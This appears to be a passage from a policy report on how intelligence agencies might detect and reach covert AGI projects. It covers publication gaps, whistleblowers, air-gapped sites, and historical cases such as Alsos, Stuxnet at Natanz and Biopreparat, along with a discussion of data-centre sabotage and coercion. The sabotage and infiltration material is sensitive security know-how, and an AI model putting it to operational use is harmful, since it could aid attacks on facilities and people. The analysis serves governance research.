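Hannas and colleagues also list the "disappearance" of important researchers, or of whole lines of research, as a possible warning sign. The best-known precedent is from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to his discovery that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. He found none, and he noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, one of the busiest subjects in physics three years earlier. He concluded that the work had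 become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet bomb programme.

Flyorov was right, and his reasoning was sound because the silence had few other explanations. The strength of such a clue is the chance that a scientist stops publishing after joining a secret project, divided by the chance that the scientist would stop anyway. Suppose that 90 per cent of those who join a secret project stop publishing. If only 5 per cent of other scientists stop, one person's silence multiplies the odds that they joined a secret project by 18. If 60 per cent of the others stop, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

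AI companies now have commercial reasons to withhold details of their research. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the training method, and other leading developers also withhold important methods. A researcher who moves from a university to one of these companies may therefore stop publishing even if they are not doing secret work for a government.

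A covert project might leave scientists in their usual jobs. Levin and Maas point out that the Manhattan Project gathered top scientists at a remote site, but a state could pursue AGI by secretly funding private companies and spreading the work over many places. The staff would have the same job titles as before, and some could keep publishing harmless papers.

It is still worth noticing when university researchers stop publishing, since their careers depend on it, especially if several specialists in a narrow field stop in the same year. But Flyorov could not tell from the gap in the journals where the bomb programme was or how far it had got. Soviet spies in Britain had already supplied more detail than the journals could. Scientists on secret projects also keep writing papers for each other. During the war, German uranium researchers circulated theirs in a top-secret series and could not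 keep copies. An agency would learn far more from such papers than from a gap in the journals, but it would need someone inside the project to pass them on.

### Informers and interviews

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, partly because there are strong precedents. Both methods can also test many kinds of claims, from claims about how a developer works to claims about what a chip factory makes.

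The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations, along with relatives who help them. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting, and member states would offer asylum to informers and their families. Scher would add rewards, modelled on the American programme for reporting financial misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission. That programme gives informers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret foreign laboratory would not pay any penalties, so governments would have to fund the rewards themselves. A state running such a laboratory would also ignore the treaty's protections, so the informer would have to rely on asylum abroad, which may be of little use to someone whose parents or children cannot leave.

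A project with many staff is much more likely to be exposed. If each employee has a chance p of reporting the project in a given year, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of n employees reports it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is half a per cent, the chance of exposure within a year is 99 per cent for a project with 1,000 staff, 63 per cent for one with 200 and 6 per cent for one with 12. These figures are probably too high for a well-run state project, whose managers would choose loyal people, watch them closely and let most of them believe they were building something ordinary.

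Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted research or now worked close to it, rather than wait for someone to come forward. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though an official in the room could also stop the researcher from speaking freely. Comparing answers from several interviews might be more useful than any single one, because former colleagues hiding where a missing researcher had gone would all have to tell the same story. Scher also proposes that five or more employees from different parts of an organisation regularly sign statements that it is doing no forbidden research, though he accepts that this would not work against a highly competent adversary.

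Reliable lie detection would make this tracking much stronger. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their personnel to take polygraph tests, which record physical reactions such as pulse and sweating. Scher acknowledges, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but he thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

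That may be true for one suspect, but it is a poor reason to test everybody. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 researchers at leading companies secretly work on a forbidden project, and a test flags 80 per cent of them but also 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag 16 guilty people and 498 innocent ones.

### What surveillance does to scientists

Those 498 people would have good reason to resent the system, and some might leave the field or the country. In 1950 American authorities withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, over alleged communist links and restricted his movements for the next five years. He left for China in 1955 and became the leading figure in its missile programme.

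A more recent example is the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors charged several academics over undisclosed links to China and then dropped a number of the cases. Academic groups complained that the programme was frightening scientists of Chinese origin out of American research. When the department ended it, the official in charge said he had seen no sign of bias in its decisions but accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful impression. Both episodes involved much more than reading people's papers, so they are better evidence about the effects of false accusation than about watch lists, though a list that produces many false alarms can lead to false accusations.

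Surveillance could also make published research less useful as evidence. If scientists know that certain words in a paper will attract an agency's attention, they can choose other words or publish less. Some of Scher's mechanisms, such as reviewing research before publication, would shrink the public record further. His sting operations, in which officers pose as recruiters for a covert project, might make researchers wary of legitimate job offers as well as offers from real covert projects.

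Supporters of monitoring have some fair replies. Much of a watch list consists of things that scientists chose to publish, and reading them is far less intrusive than tapping a phone. Scher also regards whistleblower schemes as minimally invasive. Hannas and colleagues admit that a government watch list can look like an unfriendly act, but they answer that China has run its own network to follow foreign science since 1958, aimed mainly at the United States and with a staff of about 100,000. This answers the charge that monitoring China is unfair, but it doesn't help individual scientists who come under suspicion.

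Emigration would be less of a problem if nearly every country applied the same rules, though any country that stayed out could offer jobs to researchers who wanted to leave. Governments could also give researchers a reason to stay. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work and in touch with colleagues abroad. The draft treaty cites it as a precedent for tracking AI researchers' employment. A similar scheme for AI researchers would cost more because their salaries are higher, but it would help governments keep track of them without treating them as suspects.

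### People who are on no list

Bostrom allowed in *Superintelligence* that the last critical idea might come from one person or a small group. That person could be a newcomer. About 4.8 million students have taken the computer scientist Andrew Ng's online machine learning course, and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025. If one in 100,000 Hugging Face users could make an important discovery, there would be 80 such people, many with no record to distinguish them from other users.

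Most newcomers would become easier to notice once they needed more chips or experienced help. According to the draft treaty, a determined intelligence community would probably notice large efforts, but would be less likely to notice a few researchers using ordinary hardware to develop a different kind of machine intelligence. Bostrom's claim is therefore probably right about established researchers, but tracking them offers little protection if the key idea comes from someone else and needs little computing power.

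AI systems that do research are a bigger threat to this kind of monitoring. Scher writes that AI research currently needs both human experts and computing power, but that computing power alone would be enough once AI systems were good at research. Software has no career history to track and does not defect. If using it let a project shrink from 200 people to 12, the yearly chance of exposure in the example above would fall from 63 to 6 per cent.

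Companies that rent out AI models could look for customers who use them for forbidden research. Many already use automated filters to detect other misuse. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to make the filters detect AI research too, but hard to prove to inspectors that they covered everything. A group running its own copy of a capable model would avoid these filters, but an agency could still try to find the group's chips or the few people who kept them running.

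## Reaching groups that have no internet connection

An air gap prevents an agency from doing much of its usual work remotely. Hackers in another country cannot break into the training computers, copy the code or read what the researchers write to each other on that network. Analysts also cannot see who connects to whom, when, and how much data moves, which often reveals a site's purpose even when they cannot read the contents.

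But the air gap isolates only the network. The staff still have phones, families and bank accounts, and some eventually leave. Suppliers and repair crews visit, and somebody has to carry in each new model or dataset. A large site will usually have a second, connected network for wages and purchasing, which an agency can attack like any other. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* adds that specialists can learn about the models in a building from its power use and electromagnetic emissions, though they would normally need instruments nearby.

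Most of these traces help an agency find a site, but few show what the researchers are doing there. To learn that, an agency needs a person who works at the site, a device that somebody carries in, or the researchers' files.

### Three isolated groups

The table shows three invented groups, using the earlier cost and power figures for clusters of each size. The last column is based on an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance each year that any given member tells a foreign agency about the project. That is a fiftieth of the rate in the earlier example, because an isolated group would choose its people carefully and watch them.

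| Group | Staff | H100s | Power | Cost of cluster | Chance that somebody tells within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State site | 3,000 | 100,000 | 150 megawatts | $4.5 billion | 78% |
| Company-sized team | 200 | 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | $45 million | 10% |
| Small group | 5 | 8 | 12 kilowatts | $360,000 | 0.25% |

At the state site, construction work or a new power line would probably draw attention first, perhaps years before the site opened. If the state put the cluster inside an existing factory, the first clue would more likely be the chip purchases. The next clue would be the staff. The American atomic bomb project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and at Los Alamos it housed scientists and their families behind fences and monitored their contact with outsiders. An AI project would need far fewer people, but a new closed town is still hard to hide, so an agency would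 very probably notice something.

An agency that learned of the site might not learn what it was for. Most of the 3,000 would be guards, electricians, cooks and technicians who knew little about the research. AI Frontiers quotes Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, as saying that the strictest isolation would apply only to small groups working directly on the leading models. If 100 people at the site understood its purpose, the chance that one of them told an agency within five years would be 5 per cent. An agency could easily hear from an electrician that a secret site existed and then wait many years for somebody who could explain its purpose.

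An agency would probably have the company-sized team's name on file because it bought 1,000 chips, but would have no reason to investigate, since plenty of ordinary businesses bought as many. An air gap is not suspicious in itself either, since banks and defence contractors also isolate sensitive systems. The clue most likely to stand out is that a firm keeps hiring people who can train large models but has nothing to sell. A former employee might also talk, as people can leave a company more easily than a closed state site. If the agency became suspicious, officials with a warrant could settle the matter in a few days in a friendly country, but in a hostile one the agency would need an informer.

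The five people with eight chips would probably draw no attention. If they were exposed, it would be through a quarrel, a boast or a worried relative. Once an agency knew the address, they would be the easiest of the three groups to reach, at least where the local police were willing to help. The state site is fairly easy to find but very hard to enter.

### Alsos and the judgement of Heisenberg

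In late 1943, the American army set up the Alsos mission to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. According to *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014), the mission had 70 American scientists, 17 people from Allied countries and a few technical officers. The scientists worked out which people and places mattered, and soldiers under Colonel Boris Pash seized them so that the scientists could question the people and read captured papers.

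A lot of desk work came first. An American office in London interviewed refugee scientists, studied German physics journals and listed the scientists and sites of interest. Aircraft photographed a uranium mine, and analysts estimated its output from the size of the waste heaps. In an interview held by the American Institute of Physics, one physicist recalled making his own list. He noticed that a student in Leipzig had thanked another professor for help on a subject that would have interested Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. He concluded that Heisenberg was busy with something else. He also noted who was writing summaries of papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation. His list was incomplete, but his impression that Germany had "some mild work going on, but no crash program" was right.

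The mission's first trip, to Italy, found little about nuclear research. In August 1944 it reached Paris and questioned the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who named several German scientists who had used his laboratory. Papers and interviews in France and the Netherlands then led the team to the University of Strasbourg. In late November it found a nuclear laboratory there in the grounds of a hospital, where the physicists tried to pass as medical staff. The documents showed that Germany had no bomb and no practical way to enrich uranium, and listed four other places where nuclear work was going on.

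Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, attributed this success to speed. The team surprised witnesses and arrived before anyone could remove or alter the papers. Goudsmit also wrote that most of the mission's findings were negative. A search for hidden AI projects would probably produce mostly negative findings too, and these can be valuable if people believe them. Not everyone believed the mission's findings. A surprise German offensive in December 1944 damaged confidence in Allied intelligence generally, and rumours of a German bomb lasted into March 1945.

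Alsos got its answer about a year after it began, because Allied armies were conquering the territory. Pash counted nine operations under enemy fire, four of them ahead of the front line. No agency could work this way in peacetime. The Americans also kept the soldiers ignorant of the American bomb project and chose a chief scientist who had never worked on it, so that anyone captured would have nothing to reveal. That precaution would be hard to repeat when investigating AI research, because the people best able to judge a rival's laboratory are likely to know their own side's methods.

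#### Moe Berg in Zurich

About three weeks after the Strasbourg discovery, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), a wartime forerunner of the CIA, sent Moe Berg, a retired baseball catcher with a gift for languages, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Berg had interviewed two leading Italian physicists earlier that year, who suspected that a German bomb would take at least a decade.

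On 18 December 1944 Berg sat in the lecture room with a pistol in his pocket. Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover* reports that he was to put Heisenberg out of action if he heard any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. The museum describes a broader order, to shoot if there was any indication that the Germans were working on one. German scientists were doing nuclear research, so an agent who noticed this under the broader order might have killed Heisenberg over a project that posed no danger.

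Heisenberg talked about an unrelated part of physics, and Berg left the pistol in his pocket. Berg later joined Heisenberg at a dinner given by the Swiss host, Paul Scherrer, who was already an OSS source, and again heard nothing alarming.

Berg's judgement was correct, but the evidence for it was very weak. His German was rusty and he had no training in physics. According to Smithsonian magazine, his biographer Nicholas Dawidoff thinks Berg probably relied on the expressions of Scherrer and the other scientists in the room. Heisenberg could have given the same lecture if the bomb had been nearly ready. The papers from Strasbourg were far better evidence, and the Americans already had them. After the Allies captured Heisenberg and nine other German scientists, they still held them in a bugged English house for six months to hear what they said in private.

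### An insider at Natanz

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was underground, heavily guarded, and not connected to the internet. Stuxnet, sabotage software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, still reached the computers controlling the centrifuges that enriched the uranium. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* has published two accounts of how Stuxnet got into the plant, and they disagree about who put it there.

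NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarises the earlier account, in which the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, broke into the email of Iran's defence establishment in 2000. Western services learned of the secret project at Natanz from that break-in. So hacking could find the site even though it could not reach the machines inside.

In 2004 American and Israeli services asked the AIVD to get them access to the plant. The AIVD created two companies with Iranian employees, references and a record of earlier work. The Iranians became suspicious of one company, and it never got in, but the other, an installation firm, did. An Iranian engineer working for the AIVD visited the plant several times and collected information about its control systems, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt their software. Around September 2007 he brought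 the software in on a USB stick.

*De Volkskrant* returned to the story in January 2024 after interviewing dozens of people, 19 of them from the Dutch services. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the newspaper this time named the insider as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer whom the AIVD had recruited in 2005. He did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. In this version, the software arrived in a water pump, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump*. Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet in detail, replied that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it. Michael Hayden, who led the CIA at the time, would not confirm the method because it is still secret. The reports differ on whether van Sabben died two weeks or two years after the attack.

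The details are therefore doubtful. In both versions, though, the AIVD recruited someone at American and Israeli request whose ordinary work took him into the plant, and the sabotage followed in 2007. This is believable, since whoever wrote Stuxnet clearly knew a lot about the equipment at Natanz.

Its effect is also uncertain. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* says nobody knows the full extent of the damage, though it seems to have forced Iran to stop enriching uranium several times. In 2010 Iran's president admitted problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the Dutch reports describe a delay of years. By late 2023 Iran was still enriching uranium at Natanz, to 60 per cent purity, not far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a weapon.

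In 2009 and 2010 the attackers released new versions of the software through five Iranian companies that supplied nuclear sites. It then spread to tens of thousands of computers around the world, and researchers discovered it. An attacker who goes through suppliers can get software across an air gap without an agent at the site, but has much less control over where else it spreads.

### The archive in Tehran

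Israel stole Iran's nuclear archive from a building, so it did not need a network connection to reach the records. On the night of 31 January 2018, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered a warehouse in a commercial district of southern Tehran and took about half a ton of material, including some 50,000 pages and 163 compact discs. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed part of it publicly on 30 April.

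Israeli officials told American reporters that the Mossad had watched the warehouse since Iran began moving the files there in 2016. They said the agents knew which of the dozens of safes held the most important designs and when the guards would return in the morning, which gave them about six and a half hours. Nearly everything known about the operation comes from these officials, who had good reason to make their service look impressive. Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries, but American and European officials who studied them thought they were genuine.

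The archive described a weapons programme that Iran had largely stopped in 2003. It gave names, designs and places in far more detail than outsiders had seen before, and it helped the International Atomic Energy Agency decide which undeclared sites to ask about. Samples that inspectors took at two such sites in 2020 contained particles of processed uranium. But papers from before 2003 could reveal little about what Iran was doing in 2018.

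A raid on an AI project could bring back more up-to-date information. An agency that took a secret model's weights could test what the model can do, which is much better evidence than an old design or a conversation over dinner. But the agency would then have the dangerous system, and other people could steal it in turn.

### What the agencies knew before they started

In all three operations, the agencies already knew whom or what they were after. The Americans knew that Germany had nuclear scientists and who most of them were. Western services had known about Natanz for years before anyone tried to enter it, and the Mossad had watched the warehouse for about two years. Alsos discovered new sites by following people and papers from places it had already captured. These cases suggest that an agency may be able to find the rest of a hidden AI programme once it has found one part, but that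 it has little hope of finding five people who have no connection with anything it knows about.

Each operation also depended on long observation or on someone with a natural reason to be near the target. Scherrer was Heisenberg's host in Zurich, and the insider at Natanz had work to do there. Preparation took one to three years. If a covert AI project could reach its goal in a few months, an agency that started looking for an insider only after discovering the site would probably be too late.

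These are also famous cases, and agencies seldom publicise their failures. Failures like that of the Dutch front company, which never got into Natanz, normally stay secret. The share of such operations that succeed is unknown but surely lower than these three examples suggest.

### Recruiting people inside AI projects

Intelligence agencies prefer to recruit sources before they need them. Officers look for people with access, get to know them, judge what might persuade them, and only then ask. The usual motives are money, ideology, compromising information and ego. Concern about AI may also motivate people who work on it. Mulligan (2026) writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that many potential sources are troubled by their work because they are unsure where AI is heading and what dangers it may bring. He thinks an appeal to beat China would persuade some of them, while others would want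 to hear that only the United States will develop AI carefully.

Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA until 2014, was giving his own views in the agency's journal. He offers no cases, and his appeal to worried scientists may be less persuasive than he expects. A researcher who fears AI may not trust any government with it and might prefer to talk to journalists, which would reveal a hidden project almost as well.

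He argues that AI will make human agents more important. As software makes it cheap to collect and analyse satellite pictures and intercepted messages, more countries will be able to do it, and it will give each less of an advantage. He says some secrets, such as data on air-gapped computers, will still be accessible only through people. Human agents could also help sort real information from fake. If a government generated ten false phone calls for every real one, intercepts alone might be useless, but an agent who knew a particular call had taken place could identify it as real.

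AI will also make agents harder to run. A security service used to need several teams to follow one intelligence officer properly. Cameras and facial recognition can now do much of this automatically, and because the recordings last, the service can discover a meeting weeks after it happened. Mulligan thinks a service can investigate everything a known foreign officer does but not every odd event in a city, so he expects agencies to rely more on officers with no visible connection to an embassy.

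False reports are another problem. An agent who has lost access to a project, or never had any, can use a language model run privately at home to invent convincing details. False details about sealed laboratories are hard to expose because outsiders can check so little. An agency could compare a claim about 50,000 chips with the site's power supply, but it would struggle to test a claim that the latest model could do its own research.

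Many officers might not recognise useful information about AI if they heard it. Mulligan wants all officers to learn the basic vocabulary, including those whose assignments have nothing to do with technology. This would cost little and is probably an agency's best chance of hearing about a small group, since the news would most likely come by accident from a source it had recruited for another purpose.

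His economic argument is that one more human source may become more valuable even while the total number of sources falls. That is a good reason for an agency to invest in recruitment, but a smaller total is bad for monitoring, which depends on how many projects the sources cover. The problem will grow if AI systems replace staff, since fewer people will be left to recruit.

Even a willing insider may not be able to bring much out. AI Frontiers reports that the National Security Agency changed its rules after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets in 2013. It now requires two people to approve decisions about sensitive data and watches staff for unusual behaviour. An AI project with similar rules could stop one person from copying the weights, but it could not easily stop that person from describing from memory what the model did last week.

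### What special operatives could add

Police or inspectors could visit any of the three groups in a country whose government was willing to help. Special operatives matter when a hostile state protects the site, because they could do a few things there that satellites and ordinary agents cannot.

Operatives could watch a site from close by, counting shifts and deliveries or placing instruments to measure heat, vibration and emissions. This would give them a better idea of how many people worked there and how hard the machines ran, but it would reveal much less about what the researchers had achieved.

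Intelligence services could also help sources escape. In 1985 British officers smuggled Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for them for 11 years, out of the Soviet Union in the boot of a car. His wife and daughters had to wait until 1991 to join him. The prospect of rescue might persuade some AI researchers to talk, particularly if it included their families, but a service could manage only a few such escapes. Each disappearance would also alert the project's leaders.

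Sabotage has attracted the most attention. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes a visit in November 2024 to an American data centre with former special forces operators. They asked who made the fire alarms and which company had constructed the building, since a supplier might be the easiest way in. They judged that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a facility worth $2 billion, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Nobody has tested these estimates, which come from a study that argues for much more spending on security. They also concern a commercial building whose owners had not prepared for such an attack. The operators thought simple, cheap additions would block some versions of it, and a secret state site would presumably have them.

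Sabotage can also be too subtle for the victim to recognise. SecurityWeek reported in April 2026 on Fast16, a program older than Stuxnet that tampered with the results of high-precision calculations. Similar interference with an AI training run might produce a worse model, and the developers might blame their own methods.

An AI project can recover from some damage more easily than an enrichment plant. Iran had to replace its broken centrifuges, but an AI developer can restore weights and code from copies kept elsewhere. Destroying the chips sets the project back further, because it must then buy or make new ones. But a state that kept spare chips at several sites might lose only a few weeks.

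#### Escalation and the case for coercion

A government that catches foreigners near a secret AI site cannot know whether they came to spy or to sabotage. According to the 2019 account, one man did both at Natanz, where the information he collected on his early visits made the sabotage possible. Given this precedent, a state that discovers even a harmless informer in its data centre could reasonably fear an attack.

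Retaliation may take a different form from the original operation. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers working for Iran disrupted the websites of dozens of American banks, and some American officials saw this partly as revenge for Stuxnet. Leaders may also be drawn into a conflict without knowing what their own side has done. DutchNews.nl reports that nobody told the Dutch government that a Dutch citizen had carried out the sabotage. The states most likely to build a secret frontier-scale AI project also have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have at the time.

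Defenders of coercion reply that the alternative may be worse. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the danger of one state controlling superintelligence alone, damage to a data centre would be minor by comparison. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends that any American programme include, from the start, operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. It also recommends better defences at home so that the United States could identify an attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate. If both sides followed this advice, each would attempt sabotage while getting better at proving the other side's attacks.

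Coercion can be justified, but much depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose a dangerous site will certainly cause a disaster unless somebody stops it, and a raid has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war. If an agency is 50 per cent sure the site is dangerous, and the raid has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it for good, the raid has a one in four chance of preventing a disaster. It is then worth the risk if the disaster would be at least 0.4 times as bad as the war. If the agency is only 5 per cent sure, and the raid has a 20 per cent chance of success because the project keeps copies elsewhere, the chance of preventing a disaster falls to one in a hundred, and the disaster would have to be at least ten times as bad as the war.

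People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction might accept even those odds. But an agency that knows only a building's size and power supply has little basis for estimating the odds at 5 rather than 50 per cent, and an air gap makes it much harder to learn more.

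## How well agencies have found secret weapons programmes

Governments have hidden weapons programmes from each other since the Second World War. Agencies' record in finding them is the best available evidence of how well they would find a hidden AI project, and both sides of the debate over feasibility can cite it. The table covers the best-known cases. "Discovery" means that a foreign agency understood roughly what the programme was. The times are approximate because the start of a programme is often debatable.

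| Programme | Size | Time before discovery | What gave it away | Accuracy of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Nearly 129,000 staff at its peak | Almost none for the Soviet Union; three years for Germany and Japan | Spies inside it; for Germany and Japan, Hiroshima | Soviet Union well informed; Germany and Japan expected no wartime bomb |
| First Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | Hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them prisoners | Existence known early; test found within days | Radioactive dust | Most likely date almost four years too late |
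| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat), from about 1972 | About 30,000 staff | 17 years | A defector | Programme suspected, size badly underestimated |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment, 1982–91 | Thousands of staff, more than 20 sites | 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors | Mostly missed |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | A few scientists in a sect of about 10,000 | 5 years | Its own attacks, and residue in soil | Unknown to foreign agencies |
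| Libya and the Khan network, 1997–2003 | A small programme supplied by foreign dealers | About 3 years | Sources in the network and a seized cargo | Right about equipment, too early on dates |
| Syria's Al Kibar reactor, 2001–07 | One reactor | 6 years | Photographs taken inside | Right about the reactor, unsure about its purpose |
| North Korean enrichment plant, 2009–10 | About 2,000 centrifuges | 18 months | North Korea showed it to visitors | Enrichment suspected, plant missed |
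| Iraq, 2002–03 | No active programme | – | – | False alarm |

Satellites alone exposed none of these programmes. In most cases somebody inside talked, or an agency stole records.

Germany and Japan both had physicists who knew that an atomic bomb was possible. But a committee of Japanese scientists concluded in 1943 that even the United States would struggle to make one during the war, and Heisenberg, secretly recorded while the Allies held him in England, doubted the news of Hiroshima. Neither country put much effort into looking for a project that its experts thought impractical. An agency whose advisers believe AGI is decades away could easily make the same mistake.

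The United States underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The head of the Manhattan Project, Leslie Groves, expected it to take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Declassified papers collected by Burr (2009) show that the CIA's estimates were closer but still too late. In 1948 and 1949 it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

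Five days after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, an American aircraft with special filters picked up dust from the explosion. The dust set off the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, but these false alarms did no harm because scientists could check each one with more flights and laboratory tests. The network had been running routinely only since that spring, so the United States might have missed a test a year earlier. The CIA's analysts had ignored their own agency's reports that the Soviets were buying purified calcium for making uranium metal. Three days before Truman announced the test, they repeated their estimate that the Soviets would probably have a bomb in 1953.

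American intelligence did much better against Germany than against the Soviet Union. The historian Vince Houghton's explanation, as Jackson summarises it in *Book Review Roundtable*, is that Groves ran the whole effort against Germany, whereas several organisations shared the work on the Soviet Union. Poor organisation clearly did some damage, but Groves's team also had an army to take it into German laboratories.

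### Biopreparat: 30,000 people and one defector

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972, and at about the same time began a new programme to make them, using genetic engineering to produce deadlier and hardier germs. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the whole Soviet effort by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme.

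Because the Soviet biological weapons programme was illegal, its managers classified it more highly than nuclear weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks only a few members of the General Staff knew about it when planning began. The Soviet Union could also point to a real civilian programme, since a 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

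Western agencies had many signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, in its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, attributed the outbreak to an accident at a military site. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible until they investigated in the city in 1992. In a declassified assessment, the CIA said that Soviet scientists might have tested prototypes of new agents as early as 1981, but that the evidence did not "incontrovertibly tie" those agents to the testing it had seen. By 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, in its report *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*.

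The agencies were therefore right that a programme existed. They learned its size only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to *Biopreparat*, on the website CounterVortex, he said the programme was ten times larger than Western experts had thought. *Under the Microscope*, a study of declassified American documents, attributes the underestimate mainly to the nature of biological research, which looks much the same whether its purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. AI research also looks much the same whatever its purpose.

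Zilinskas and a colleague asked former Biopreparat scientists how the Soviet military planned to use its biological weapons. The scientists could offer only educated guesses, because none of those interviewed had a high enough clearance to know. Many guessed that the target was China.

The case also suggests that a large staff is less likely to expose a secret programme than it seems. The earlier example of a secret AI site assumed that each of its 3,000 staff had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of telling a foreign agency. At that rate, an organisation of 30,000 would produce three informers a year. If Biopreparat averaged 20,000 staff over the 15 years before Pasechnik left, and he was the first to talk, the rate was about 1 in 300,000. The AI site's chance of exposure within five years would then be 5 per cent instead of 78 per cent. One defection is weak evidence for any rate, and earlier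 informers may have told agencies things that never became public. But Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and a state hiding an AI project could restrict its staff in the same way.

Zilinskas thinks a false alarm on the Soviet side probably helped to create the programme. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet work, probably argued that Washington had lied and moved its research to companies and universities, and Soviet military intelligence tended to exaggerate American threats. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article by a doctor about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet journal would rarely have printed such an article without official approval, so Soviet officers probably took it as a sign of an American project. The Soviet records are still secret, so this is partly guesswork. A government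 could read as much into an American company's boasts about superintelligence.

### Al Kibar and the plant at Yongbyon

Syria began building a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001. The builders hid its shape with plain outer walls and a roof, and drew cooling water from the Euphrates through buried pipes. The site had no obvious air defences to suggest that the building mattered.

American officials explained in April 2008 how they had identified Syria's secret nuclear reactor. They had known since the 1990s that Syrian and North Korean nuclear specialists were in contact, and in 2005 they heard of a joint project somewhere in the region. Satellite photographs of the area showed a large, odd building, but analysts could not tell what it was for. In spring 2007 they obtained photographs taken inside the building, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. According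 to press accounts, Israeli agents had copied pictures from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. Israel bombed the site that September, when the reactor was nearly ready to run.

This was a late success. American agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting its plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it partly for that reason. Photographs of a reactor core at least show that it is a reactor, but photographs of servers would not show whether they were used for AGI research.

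North Korea's enrichment plant shows what a state can hide inside a building that agencies already know about. International inspectors left Yongbyon in April 2009. In November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, into an old fuel factory there and showed him a modern hall with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. American agencies had suspected for years that the country was enriching uranium, and Yongbyon was one of the most closely photographed places in the world. But centrifuges are compact and use little power, so installing them had changed almost nothing that a satellite could see. A cluster of a few thousand AI chips would be about as easy to install.

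### Iraq: a miss, then a false alarm

After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. It mainly used large electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that most Western experts thought too inefficient for anyone to use. American air planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the Gulf War began in 1991, but inspectors later found more than 20 sites. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how this failure led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives international inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it.

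It also made analysts more suspicious of Iraq. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and already had chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The presidential commission cited earlier on Libya called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

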